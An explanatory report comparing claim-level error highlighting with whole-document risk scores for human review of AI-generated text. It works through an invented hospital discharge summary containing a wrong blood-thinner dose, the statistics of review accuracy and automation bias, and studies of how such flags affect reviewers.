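# Flagging Individual Claims or Giving an Overall Risk Score: Two Ways to Support Human Review of AI Outputs

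## The two designs and the terms used to judge them

When an AI system writes something that matters, a person (the reviewer) usually checks it before anyone acts on it. Software can help the reviewer in two main ways. It can mark the particular statements that look wrong (claim-level flags), or it can give the whole document one number for how likely it is to contain a mistake (an overall score). Both use a detector, a model or rule that estimates where the errors are or how probable they are.

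Suppose a language model has drafted a hospital discharge summary, which describes a patient's stay for the doctors who take over afterwards. Nine of its ten claims are right. The tenth lists the patient's discharge dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, as 5 mg twice a day, but the chart has 2.5 mg. One version of the software highlights "5 mg" when the physician opens the draft. The other leaves the text plain and shows "risk of error: 40%" at the top.

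The patient is invented, but physicians already do this kind of review. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 hospital physicians received AI drafts by email every morning. In feedback on 100 drafts, they noted omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations (invented content) in 2. The physicians believed the drafts saved them more than ten minutes each, but time logs showed three minutes at best. Reading and correcting the drafts probably took much of the time that the drafting had saved. A display that cut checking time without causing physicians to miss the wrong dose would therefore be useful.

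### Where to look, or whether to look

The highlight on the dose helps the physician decide where to look. The 40% figure only helps her decide whether to look, or how hard, and mostly by comparison with other drafts. With twelve drafts and time for four, she can open the four with the highest figures. But if she has a single draft that she has to sign anyway, all she can do is read the ten claims. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring short stretches of text, draws a similar contrast between whole-output scores, which force an all-or-nothing decision, and local scores, which allow targeted checking. A whole-document figure can also hide a local problem. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) gives an example in which the model's confidence dipped at one unsupported statement while the response as a whole still looked confident.

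Flags highlight words in the output, so they cannot mark an omission. Omissions were the most common fault in the Stanford pilot. They were also the reason a physician rated one draft, the only one to receive such a rating, as likely to cause moderate harm. That draft reported a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the nine-day treatment was already complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent something else. Independent reviewers later judged that the draft posed no risk. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who gave 147 sets of comments on AI chart summaries likewise reported missing information more often than hallucinations. An overall score could cover omissions because it applies to the whole document, but whether a particular score does so depends on how its makers compute it.

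It also matters whether an overall score gives the share of claims that are wrong or the chance that at least one is wrong, because a physician who mistakes one for the other will badly misjudge the document. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that splits an AI-written account of a hospital stay into separate claims and compares each with the patient's record. For one patient, it rated 90% of the claims supported (27 claims), 7% not supported (2 claims) and 3% not addressed (1 claim). The 90% figure sounds reassuring even though the checker found two claims that the record did not support. In the apixaban summary, 90% of the claims are also right, but the summary is certain to contain an error.

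### Displays between the word and the whole document

Real displays cover most of the range between the two versions of the discharge summary. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) built three for the same set of medical answers in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. One shaded individual words in red, darker where the model was less sure. Another drew the answer as a diagram that linked a central claim to the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty figure. The third, and coarsest, showed a single uncertainty bar for the entire response.

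Sentences and claims fall in between. The comparison interface in *U-Lens* (2026) labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Arena (2026), a site where people chat with AI models, has tested a fact checker that highlights claims and gives each a percentage for how likely it is to be accurate. According to Google, the double-check button for its Gemini assistant colours a statement green where a web search finds similar content and orange where the search finds content that probably differs. The two designs are distinguished by the unit they rate, not by whether they use numbers, so Arena's percentages are not overall scores. A tool can also combine both designs, as the VeriFact checker does by producing a score sheet for the document and a result for every claim.

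A highlight often comes with a verdict, an explanation or evidence, and experiments that don't separate these are hard to interpret. A flag alone on "5 mg" marks the dose as worth checking. A verdict labels it "not supported". An explanation gives a reason, such as "the chart has a lower dose". The evidence is the chart entry itself, which the physician can read and judge without trusting the detector. For a claim that a patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock", the VeriFact checker supplied the verdict, a reason, and the nursing notes recording intubation for a procedure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated such elements by showing different groups of people different combinations of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence.

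### Counting what the detector and the reviewer get right

Suppose ten discharge summaries contain ten claims each, and five of the hundred claims are wrong, spread across four summaries. The base rate, the share that is wrong before anyone checks, is 5% for claims and 40% for summaries. The summary rate is higher because a summary counts as wrong if any of its claims is. If every claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A document can therefore be labeled "risk of error: 40%" even though each claim in it is 95% likely to be right.

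Now the detector highlights eight claims, four of which are wrong. It has made four false alarms and one miss, and its precision, the share of flags that mark real errors, is 50%. The reviewer reads everything, corrects three of the five errors and mistakenly changes two of the 95 correct claims. Her hit rate is 60% and her false-alarm rate is about 2%. After her review, 96 of the 100 claims are correct, so her accuracy is 96%. A reviewer who signed all ten summaries unread would score 95%. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of checking when errors are rare, and misses and false alarms need to be counted separately.

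A risk score is calibrated if, for example, four in ten of the summaries labeled 40% contain an error. Calibration can only be checked across a batch of documents. A useful score must also separate good cases from bad. If four in ten summaries in a batch contain an error, a detector that printed 40% on every summary would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a reviewer choose which to open. The confidence scores of the AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues tested separated good cases from bad fairly well. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly overall, but only 60.5% of the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower.

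All these counts assume that somebody knows which claims are wrong, which is easy to establish for a dose. Chung and colleagues had three clinicians label each claim, and on claims from AI-written summaries they agreed 88.5% of the time. Where at least one clinician had chosen "not supported", agreement fell to 34.0%, about what it would be if they had split two to one on every claim. Some of the false alarms an experiment counts will therefore be differences of professional opinion.

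### Seeing errors better, or only suspecting more

A display can raise the number of errors caught in two ways. It can make wrong claims easier to tell from right ones, or it can make the reviewer readier to call anything an error. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick signals out of noise, separates the two, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for people who oversee AI. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart wrong and right claims look to the reviewer. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence she wants before she calls something an error; a lower c means she wants less. With H for the hit rate, FA for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a rate into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0):

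d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here is the reviewer from the hundred claims, next to two ways in which a new display might change her work.

| | Errors corrected (of 5) | Correct claims changed (of 95) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original display | 3 | 2 | 96% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| New display makes her more suspicious | 4 | 7 | 92% | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| New display helps her see errors | 4 | 2 | 97% | 2.9 | 0.6 |

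Both new displays bring her to four errors out of five, and a study that counted only errors caught would rate them equal. With one of them, though, she has learned nothing about which claims are wrong. (Counts this small need care. A single summary with one error gives a hit rate of either 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding a half to the hits and one to the number of errors, and pooling several documents.)

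More suspicion is not always a bad thing. The same work gives the standard formula for the best threshold, β*, which states how many times likelier the evidence should be under "error" than under "correct" before the reviewer acts:

β* = [P(correct) / P(error)] × [(value of leaving a correct claim alone + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

If 5% of claims are wrong, there are 19 correct claims for every wrong one. When the stakes are equal, a reviewer should change a claim only if the evidence she sees is at least 19 times as likely for a wrong claim as for a correct one. If correcting a wrong claim matters 19 times as much as leaving a correct one alone, that threshold falls to 1. A more suspicious reviewer may therefore well be the better one for claims about blood thinners.

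A display can shift people's criterion without significantly changing their sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some of them with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there (c was 0.19 lower than for people working alone, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation and uncertainty cues). A group that could explore the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift. Task knowledge predicted sensitivity but did not protect against the shift in criterion. The experiment shows that people can make different kinds of mistakes while being equally accurate, but the size of the shift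 does not carry over to discharge summaries, because the tasks were word puzzles and a "hit" meant spotting a theme, not an AI mistake.

### Automation bias, overreliance and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated signal, or the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong signal, as when the detector highlights a correct dose and the physician changes it. In an omission error, the person fails to act because no signal came. For example, the detector misses the error in the apixaban dose, and the physician sees no highlight and reads past it. An overall score can cause both errors too. A falsely high risk score can lead the physician to throw out a sound draft, and a falsely low one can lead her to sign a bad draft unread.

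Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both forms. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe from lists that each contained one dangerous drug, using simulated software with rule-based alerts. Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead, the students missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of scenarios. They withheld the safe drug in 64.3% of those scenarios, against 7.4% without alerts. They made these errors even though the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and had given them a drug reference. One weakness is that the missing alert and the false alert always occurred together, so the false alert may have caused some of the extra misses by distracting the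 students. Another is that the participants were students, not practising doctors.

Other writers draw the boundaries differently. According to Langer, Lazar and Baum, the EU's AI Act uses "automation bias" for overtrust in AI outputs generally. "Overreliance" is better used for a result, accepting AI output or advice that is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists automation bias among the mechanisms that researchers use to explain it. The distinction is useful here because there are two automated systems, the one that wrote the summary and the one that checks it. A physician without a detector can overrely on the draft simply because it reads well. If she doesn't check the dose because the detector left it unmarked, automation bias towards the detector has led her to overrely on the draft.

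Alert fatigue is the opposite problem. After many false or useless flags, the physician stops paying attention to them and passes over the highlighted dose. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), human factors researchers call this neglect disuse and contrast it with misuse, or over-reliance. The two can look identical from outside, since the wrong dose goes into the signed summary either way. Their remedies conflict because a detector that flags more leaves fewer unmarked errors for a trusting reviewer to miss, but usually gives a tired reviewer more flags to ignore.

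### Separate figures for when the AI is right and when it is wrong

On a yes-or-no question, a person is correct if they agree with a right AI answer or disagree with a wrong one. In the group that saw no uncertainty display, Villavicencio and colleagues found that participants agreed with the AI 82.0% of the time when its answer was right and 47.2% when it was wrong, so their own accuracy was 82.0% and 52.8%, respectively. A display that only pushed people towards the AI would raise the first accuracy figure and lower the second. It would therefore look like an improvement in a test where most of the AI's answers were right. In this experiment half the answers were wrong, so an equal push on both kinds of question would not change average accuracy.

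Reviewers' overall accuracy can be much higher than their accuracy when the tool is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 images in the main set, which puts the inexperienced readers' overall accuracy at about 62%. If the tool had been wrong for one image in twenty and these readers had behaved the same way, their overall accuracy would have been about 77%, but they would still have misrated about four in five of the images where the tool was wrong.

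## How claim flags and overall scores are computed

How often a detector is wrong, and on which claims, depends on its design. Most detectors that flag claims split the text into claims, check each one, compare the result with a threshold, and then mark the words in any claim that fails. An overall score can be calculated from the same claim results or without considering individual claims.

### Splitting the text into claims

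Suppose the discharge summary contains the sentence "She went home on apixaban 5 mg twice a day for atrial fibrillation." It makes at least four claims: that she takes apixaban, that each dose is 5 mg, that she takes it twice a day, and that she takes it for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Only the 5 mg is wrong. A detector that checks the sentence as a whole can reject it but can't identify the dose as the error.

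*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a splitter that uses a language model at each stage. Claimify discards content that can't be verified, then checks the rest for ambiguity. If the surrounding text makes clear what an ambiguous phrase refers to, Claimify rewrites the sentence to say so. If not, it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It then splits the remaining sentences into claims that make sense on their own, with inferred words in brackets. Dropping ambiguous sentences avoids verdicts on things the writer never meant, but it also leaves some sentences unmarked only because the software never checked them.

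A claim can change meaning when it is taken out of context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith defends government regulation. The shortened claim "John Smith supports government regulations" may look false, because a search could find that he opposes regulation in other fields. They therefore treat missing context as a fault only if adding it would change the verdict. The apixaban claim could fail this test. If the patient took 5 mg before her admission and 2.5 mg afterwards, the claim "the patient took apixaban 5 mg" matches the chart, but the original sentence about her discharge dose does not.

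Splitters can also add too much context. *TriQua* (2026) compares several splitters and reports that VeriScore produced the most self-contained claims but sometimes added information that had no basis in the source text. A reviewer could then see a flag for something that isn't in the summary.

There is no natural smallest claim. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into two claims, which can be split further, down to "California exists". In practice, fairly small claims seem to work better than sentences. Chung and colleagues divided the same hospital narratives into 9,108 claims and 4,182 sentences, and on AI-written narratives their clinicians agreed somewhat more often about claims than about sentences. A splitter can also miss claims. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific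 adaptation* (2025), experts who assessed 104 AI-written clinical summaries put the coverage of reference claims at 92.9%, a rate at which about one claim in fourteen would never reach the checker.

### Checking each claim

The most direct check compares the claim with a document. For each claim, the VeriFact checker retrieves the most relevant facts from the patient's notes, along with the date and type of each note, and a language model chooses a verdict. Chung and colleagues report that its verdicts matched the clinicians' final labels up to 92.7% of the time. But most claims were supported, so this agreement rate is a poor measure of how many unsupported claims the checker caught.

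*Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller model to estimate whether a source supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Long sources don't fit into this model, so the software cuts them into overlapping pieces and keeps the highest support score from any piece. One supportive passage is therefore enough to clear a claim. That may be reasonable for the encyclopedia articles in the paper's dataset. In a hospital chart, however, an old entry for 5 mg could clear an incorrect discharge dose of 5 mg, even if a newer entry lists 2.5 mg.

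Other methods need no document, because they take the behaviour of the language model itself as evidence. The simplest uses token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next one. For the red word shading described earlier, Villavicencio and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in a word and displayed

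uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability).

If a drug name consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its uncertainty is 1 − (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8)^(1/3), or about 29%. This figure reflects uncertainty about wording as well as facts, because a token can have a low probability just because there were several good ways to phrase the same thing.

Repeated sampling reduces that problem by comparing meanings. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), the researchers generated ten more answers to each prompt. They then scored every claim s in the original answer by how far the new answers y₁ to yₘ supported it:

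c(s) = (1/m) × [η(y₁, s) + … + η(yₘ, s)]

Here m is the number of new answers and η is the estimated probability that an answer implies the claim. If eight of ten answers clearly imply a claim and two clearly don't, the claim gets a confidence of about 0.8. Using more than five samples brought almost no improvement.

A more elaborate version turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times, and compares the answers. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses this approach, with up to five questions per claim, to adapt methods designed for short answers. The approach worked poorly for Bouchard and colleagues, who used one question per claim, because many small claims don't make good questions. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but "comedian" and "writer" are also correct answers.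 Prompting the model to state its confidence in each claim worked better than these questions, but not as well as checking whether other samples supported the claim.

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing each token) as its input. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise invented names, dates and citations. For a token with activations h, the probe computes

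p = σ(w · h + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The training labels came from another language model, which searched the web for each name or date. Because the probe runs while the text is being written, it adds almost no computing cost.

Researchers often compare such methods using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item gets a higher risk figure than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On long answers from the model Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model reached 0.90. Two measures of the model's uncertainty, one based on token probabilities and the other on repeated samples, reached about 0.71. On medical questions absent from the training data, the better probe reached 0.91, while the token-based measure fell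 to 0.65.

Even so, a probe could easily miss the error in the apixaban dose, and so could the other methods that use no document. Five milligrams twice a day is the usual dose, so a model that had overlooked the chart entry could produce "5 mg" with high probability, repeat it in every sample and state high confidence in it. Obeso and colleagues note that they did not design their probes to find contradictions with a supplied source. Comparison with the chart is the most important check for a discharge summary.

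### Setting a threshold and marking the words

The software flags a claim if its confidence score falls below a chosen threshold. Rykov and colleagues, for example, label a fact as an error in their dataset if the probability that the source contradicts it or doesn't establish whether it is true exceeds 50%. A threshold that flags fewer claims reduces false alarms but increases misses.

The software must then find the words to highlight, which is difficult because the splitter has often rewritten them. Rykov and colleagues avoid the problem by tying each fact to words in the original text and building facts up in small steps. If the answer has the enoki mushroom growing in "northern China" and the source has only "China", their software checks "cultivated in China" and then "cultivated in northern China". Only the longer version fails, so the software marks "northern". Obeso and colleagues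 directly score names and dates, which already have clear boundaries in the text. They give each one the highest score of any token in it, since a single wrong digit can make a date wrong.

### How accurate the flags are

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested seven detection methods on 6,461 outputs in which people had marked the errors. The tasks included question answering, summarisation and translation. The paper measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of marked words that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong words that are marked). A detector scores 0.5 if, for example, both shares are half.

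A model fine-tuned on human-marked errors had the highest average F1 at the word level, 0.52. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 0.50 when prompted to reason about the errors, and it had the highest score at the sentence level, 0.69. Stronger models might do better, since none of the detectors used a leading model of late 2026.

The fine-tuned model's scores varied widely around their average. It scored 0.87 on question answering from the dataset that supplied its training examples, but 0.32 on summaries from another dataset. A different detector, trained on examples of which 96% contained errors, flagged far too much where errors were rare. Its F1 was 0.07 on answers in which about 4% of words were wrong. GPT-5-mini was more consistent, scoring between 0.40 and 0.60 on the six tasks. A hospital should therefore not rely much on a detector's published accuracy until somebody has tested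 it on that hospital's own summaries.

Word-by-word scores probably understate how useful the flags are to a reviewer. GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 74.9% of the errors that people had marked, but often with different boundaries. Marks that were too long included an average of 23 extra words, but a reviewer could still find the error inside them. Huang and Lane also had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, classify the 2,524 errors that GPT-5-mini had missed completely. It classified 64% of them as mistakes in the human labels. No expert verified this classification, but if it is correct, GPT-5-mini found about 89% of the real errors.

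Rare errors are hard to catch without raising many false alarms. The best probes found about 70% of invented names and dates but wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. In the earlier example of a hundred claims, five of them wrong, a probe with those rates would catch three or four errors and raise nine or ten false alarms. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production use. A weak detector can still rank claims usefully. The best claim-level methods that Bouchard and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and the topic. When they removed the half of the claims with the lowest confidence scores from biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

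### How far people agree on which words are wrong

Researchers grade detectors by comparing their output with errors that human annotators have marked, but annotators often disagree about where an error begins and ends. In the apixaban sentence, one annotator might mark "5", another "5 mg" and a third the whole phrase "apixaban 5 mg twice a day".

People agree more readily on whether a whole answer is wrong than on which parts are wrong. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), two annotators gave the same label to 271 of 300 answers. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81. When two annotators for Rykov and colleagues marked which characters were wrong in 100 long answers, kappa was 0.58. The texts also differed, so the finer marking is not the only reason for the gap. In *MisSpans* (2026), annotators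 marking false passages in fake news mostly agreed on the individual errors but less on their exact boundaries.

Agreement can be much higher. For the Arabic dataset *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), experts and reviewers reached a kappa of 0.92 on whether an answer contained an error and an F1 of 0.88 on where the error was. The reviewers were checking the experts' work, which may partly explain the high agreement.

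*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a team that built detectors for a competition and also marked the English practice set by hand. The overlap between the team's marks and the official ones, measured as the text both had marked divided by the text either had marked, averaged 0.43. The team's best detector reached 0.57 on the same measure. The team suspected that its annotators had lacked the official reference texts and followed different guidelines. The detector may therefore have matched the official marks better than the annotators did without being better at finding errors.

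In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to correct 150 Chinese answers instead of highlighting the errors, and counted every deleted word as a marked error. Agreement was 0.76, compared with 0.46 for the original highlighting of the same answers. All annotators agreed on an average of 157 wrong tokens per answer with rewriting but only 30 with highlighting. Some of that difference comes from the set-up, because four people rewrote each answer while up to six had highlighted it, and unanimity is harder among six. The rewriters also had Google or GPT-4o to help them.

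Annotators sometimes delete true statements. One answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as the first film directed by David Sandberg and added that it had won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The annotator replaced the title with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. The film did win the Palme d'Or, but Steven Soderbergh directed it, so the second sentence was out of place only because the first was wrong. A detector could reasonably mark one sentence or both.

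### Scores that bypass the claims

The easiest overall score to obtain is the model's own stated confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues used this for their single uncertainty bar, prompting the model to give a number from 0% to 100% along with its answer. They warn that models tend to be overconfident.

Token probabilities can also produce a score for a whole answer, most simply when the answer is very short. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, used about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, to which the model replied with one or two tokens. They calculated the entropy of the reply,

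u = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is low when one option dominates and high when the probability is spread over many. As a predictor of wrong answers, it had AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.77 across four models. For the model Phi-4, it reached 0.73 in biology but only 0.55 in mathematics, where more of the questions need reasoning. They also tried a large model's rating of how difficult each question was, which predicted errors no better than chance.

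A checker can also report the share of its repeated runs that agree as its confidence. The fact-checker that Jain and colleagues tested rated each sentence 50 times. Their software discarded badly formatted runs, took the most common verdict and reported the share of the remaining runs that had reached it. If 31 of 50 valid runs rate a sentence accurate, the verdict is "accurate" with 62% confidence. This share measures the consistency of the checker, not of the model that wrote the sentence. If all 50 runs miss the same chart entry, they can agree on a wrong verdict with 100% confidence.

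A trained quality estimator learns from outputs that people have already graded. In a comparison in *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting answers that depart from their source, a small model trained to judge whole answers reached an AUROC of 0.87. GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.85 without special training, and probes reached at most 0.78. The trained judge had plenty of labelled examples, and few hospitals will have as many graded discharge summaries.

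### Combining the claim probabilities

An overall score can also be computed from the confidence scores of individual claims. Bouchard and colleagues tried several methods and found that a simple average of the claim confidences best predicted an answer's accuracy. Using the lowest confidence did noticeably worse. However, they defined accuracy as the share of correct claims, which an average is well suited to predict. They note that the lowest confidence may be the better choice in high-risk uses, where any unsupported claim matters.

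A physician who has to sign the summary probably wants the chance that it contains at least one error. The calculation that gave 40% for ten equally doubtful claims also works when the claims differ. If claim i is wrong with probability pᵢ and the claims fail independently, multiplying the chances that each is right and subtracting the product from 1 gives the risk:

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

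The expected number of errors is simpler:

E = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

This sum is valid even if the claims are related, because averages always add. A reviewer can learn little from R about the work ahead, as three summaries with ten claims each illustrate.

| Ten claims | Risk of at least one error (R) | Expected errors (E) | Average confidence | Lowest confidence | Claims to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
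| Each 5% likely to be wrong, independently | 40.1% | 0.5 | 95% | 95% | All ten |
| One 40% likely to be wrong, nine certain | 40% | 0.4 | 96% | 60% | One |
| Each 5% likely to be wrong, all failing together | 5% | 0.5 | 95% | 95% | Any one |

The first two summaries would both display "risk of error: 40%". In the first, checking one claim lowers the risk only to 37%, and the physician has to check all ten to remove it. In the second, she only has to check the one doubtful claim. Claim-level figures would show her this difference immediately.

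The third summary depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model drew on another patient's chart, in which case every claim is wrong, and that otherwise every claim is right. The risk of at least one error is then 5%, and checking any one claim shows whether the rest are right. In general, R can't be lower than the largest single probability or higher than the sum of all of them. For ten claims with a 5% chance of error each, R is therefore between 5% and 50%, and the claim probabilities alone don't determine where.

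R is also sensitive to small errors in the claim probabilities. If the true figure for each of ten independent claims is 2% instead of 5%, R is 18%, and if it is 10%, R is 65%. This matters in practice because Bouchard and colleagues found that most of their claim scores were at best moderately calibrated. R also rises with the number of claims. With 25 independent claims at 5% each, it is 72%, and with a hundred it is above 99%. A hospital that ranked its summaries by R would mostly send the longest ones for review. An average avoids this but depends on how finely the software splits the text. The apixaban sentence is entirely wrong if it counts as one claim, but only a quarter wrong if it counts as four.

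### Weighting by harm

R treats a wrong telephone number and a wrong dose of a blood thinner as equally bad. To separate them, the makers of a score can give each claim a weight hᵢ for the harm an error would do and calculate the expected harm:

H = h₁p₁ + h₂p₂ + … + hₙpₙ.

Suppose a wrong dose counts as 100 and any other error as 1. In the summary with one doubtful claim, if that claim is the clinic's telephone number, H is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. In the summary with ten claims at 5% each, if one is the apixaban dose, H is 0.05 × 100 + 9 × 0.05 × 1 = 5.45, almost 14 times as high, although R is about 40% for both. The same weights can be used to order the flags within a summary, so that a slightly doubtful dose comes before a very doubtful telephone number.

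Like the expected number of errors, H doesn't require errors to be independent. But it assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harms from each error, and two errors together can do more harm than that. For example, a summary might give too high a dose and also leave out the kidney disease that makes the dose dangerous. Somebody also has to choose the weights, and different weights can change the ranking.

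### Errors that no single claim contains

Some errors lie in the connection between claims. The VeriFact checker caught the wrong reason for a patient's intubation only because the splitter had kept the cause and the event together. A finer splitter might have produced "the patient was intubated" and "the patient had worsening septic shock", and both could have passed. Obeso and colleagues describe the same difficulty with names and dates, because many factual errors connect real things in the wrong way and leave no invented item to mark. Their labelling software sometimes marked a whole phrase or clause instead.

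Readers also notice problems between sentences. In a small study for *U-Lens*, 12 people marked whatever seemed uncertain in long AI answers. One asked how something observed in 1054 could have been "first detected in 1968", though either date might have been right on its own. Rykov and colleagues' software extracts facts mainly one sentence at a time, and they acknowledge that it only partly handles errors that depend on several sentences.

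A misleading frame is even harder to flag. Suppose the summary records that the patient walked unaided on Tuesday and that she will go home without support. Both statements match the chart, and together they suggest that she can manage alone. But she fell on Thursday and has needed help since. Highlighting either statement would flag something accurate, because she did walk unaided on Tuesday and the team did plan to send her home without support. The problem is that the summary leaves out the fall, so the two statements together lead the reader to the wrong conclusion.

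A score for the whole document can account for such faults if it comes from a judge that compares the entire summary with the chart. Obeso and colleagues provide some evidence that a score for a whole answer can reflect faulty reasoning. They trained their probes only on invented names and similar details, then used the highest token score in each solution to a mathematics problem to predict whether its final answer was wrong. This score separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.88 for both Llama models, but that does not show that the reasoning failed at the highest-scoring token.

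A score that only combines claim probabilities has the same blind spots as the flags. Its makers could add a separate probability p₀ for faults outside the claims, such as omissions:

R = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)…(1 − pₙ)

With p₀ at 10% and ten independent claims at 5% each, the risk rises from 40% to 46%. The physician would learn that the summary is somewhat riskier, but not that the fall is missing. To find the fall, the software would have to split the chart into facts and list those that the summary lacks. The list would be long, because a summary is supposed to leave out most of the chart, so the software would also need a way to judge which omissions matter.

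## Whether flags help reviewers find errors in text and code

A flag improves a document only if the reviewer notices it, checks the marked words and corrects them when they are wrong. Researchers have tested how often shoppers, programmers, professional translators and people who could not read the text they were judging do this. Flags doubled the success rate in one experiment and made no clear difference in others.

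### Flags that prompt a second query

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to compare pairs of SUVs and choose the one with more cargo space for its length. Participants looked up the measurements with a search tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. One group saw answers without highlighting. A second group saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less. A third group also saw the other measurements highlighted in green.

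All three groups did well on the first two comparisons, where the tool was mostly right. On the third, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement, which the groups with highlights saw on a red background. Only 26% of people without highlights chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw red and green.

Second queries produced most of the gain. Most people without highlights decided after one query, while most people with highlights made at least two. The pattern is clearest among those who asked for the whole comparison at once. Without highlights, only 2 of the 19 people who did this followed up, although the tool misled all 19 in the third comparison. With highlights, 24 such people made 5 meaningful follow-up queries in the second comparison, where the tool was right, and 31 made 15 in the third. The red marks prompted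 checking mostly where it was needed, which is better than a general rise in suspicion, but about half of the 31 did not follow up in the third comparison.

The researchers designed the third comparison so that the model would have low confidence where it made the error. They gave the model the true measurements before every query except the first in that comparison. This made the red marks unusually reliable. It also made checking unusually easy, because anyone who asked again got an answer from a model that had the right figures. Outside an experiment, a model may well repeat its mistake when asked again.

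An earlier experiment by the same team shows an error that red marks might miss. Ninety people made similar comparisons, some with an ordinary search engine and some with a tool built on the newer GPT-3.5. The model tended to report the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the figure with them down. Of those using the GPT-3.5 tool, 47% chose the right vehicle, compared with 93% of those using the search engine, and nobody who received a wrong answer tried to refine the query. A model can assign high probability to such a mistake, just as it can to the usual dose of apixaban. GPT-3.5 did not supply token probabilities, so the researchers could not test whether highlights would have exposed the error.

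### Two ways to highlight the same code

Token probabilities worked much less well in code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, each with a flawed solution from Codex, an OpenAI coding model. Every programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens to which Codex had assigned the lowest probabilities, and one with highlights on the tokens that other programmers had tended to change.

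To produce the last kind of highlight, the researchers had nine programmers correct the solutions, with six working on each task. The researchers then highlighted every token that at least four of the six had edited. The two methods marked almost the same amount of code, 205 and 203 characters, so the experiment mainly tested where the highlights were placed.

One task was to convert a number to base 7, and the only fault that affected the tests was an extra "0" at the end of every result. The edit-based highlights marked only that "0". The probability-based highlights marked words such as "class", "if" and "return", all of them correct. Codex could probably have continued in other reasonable ways at those points.

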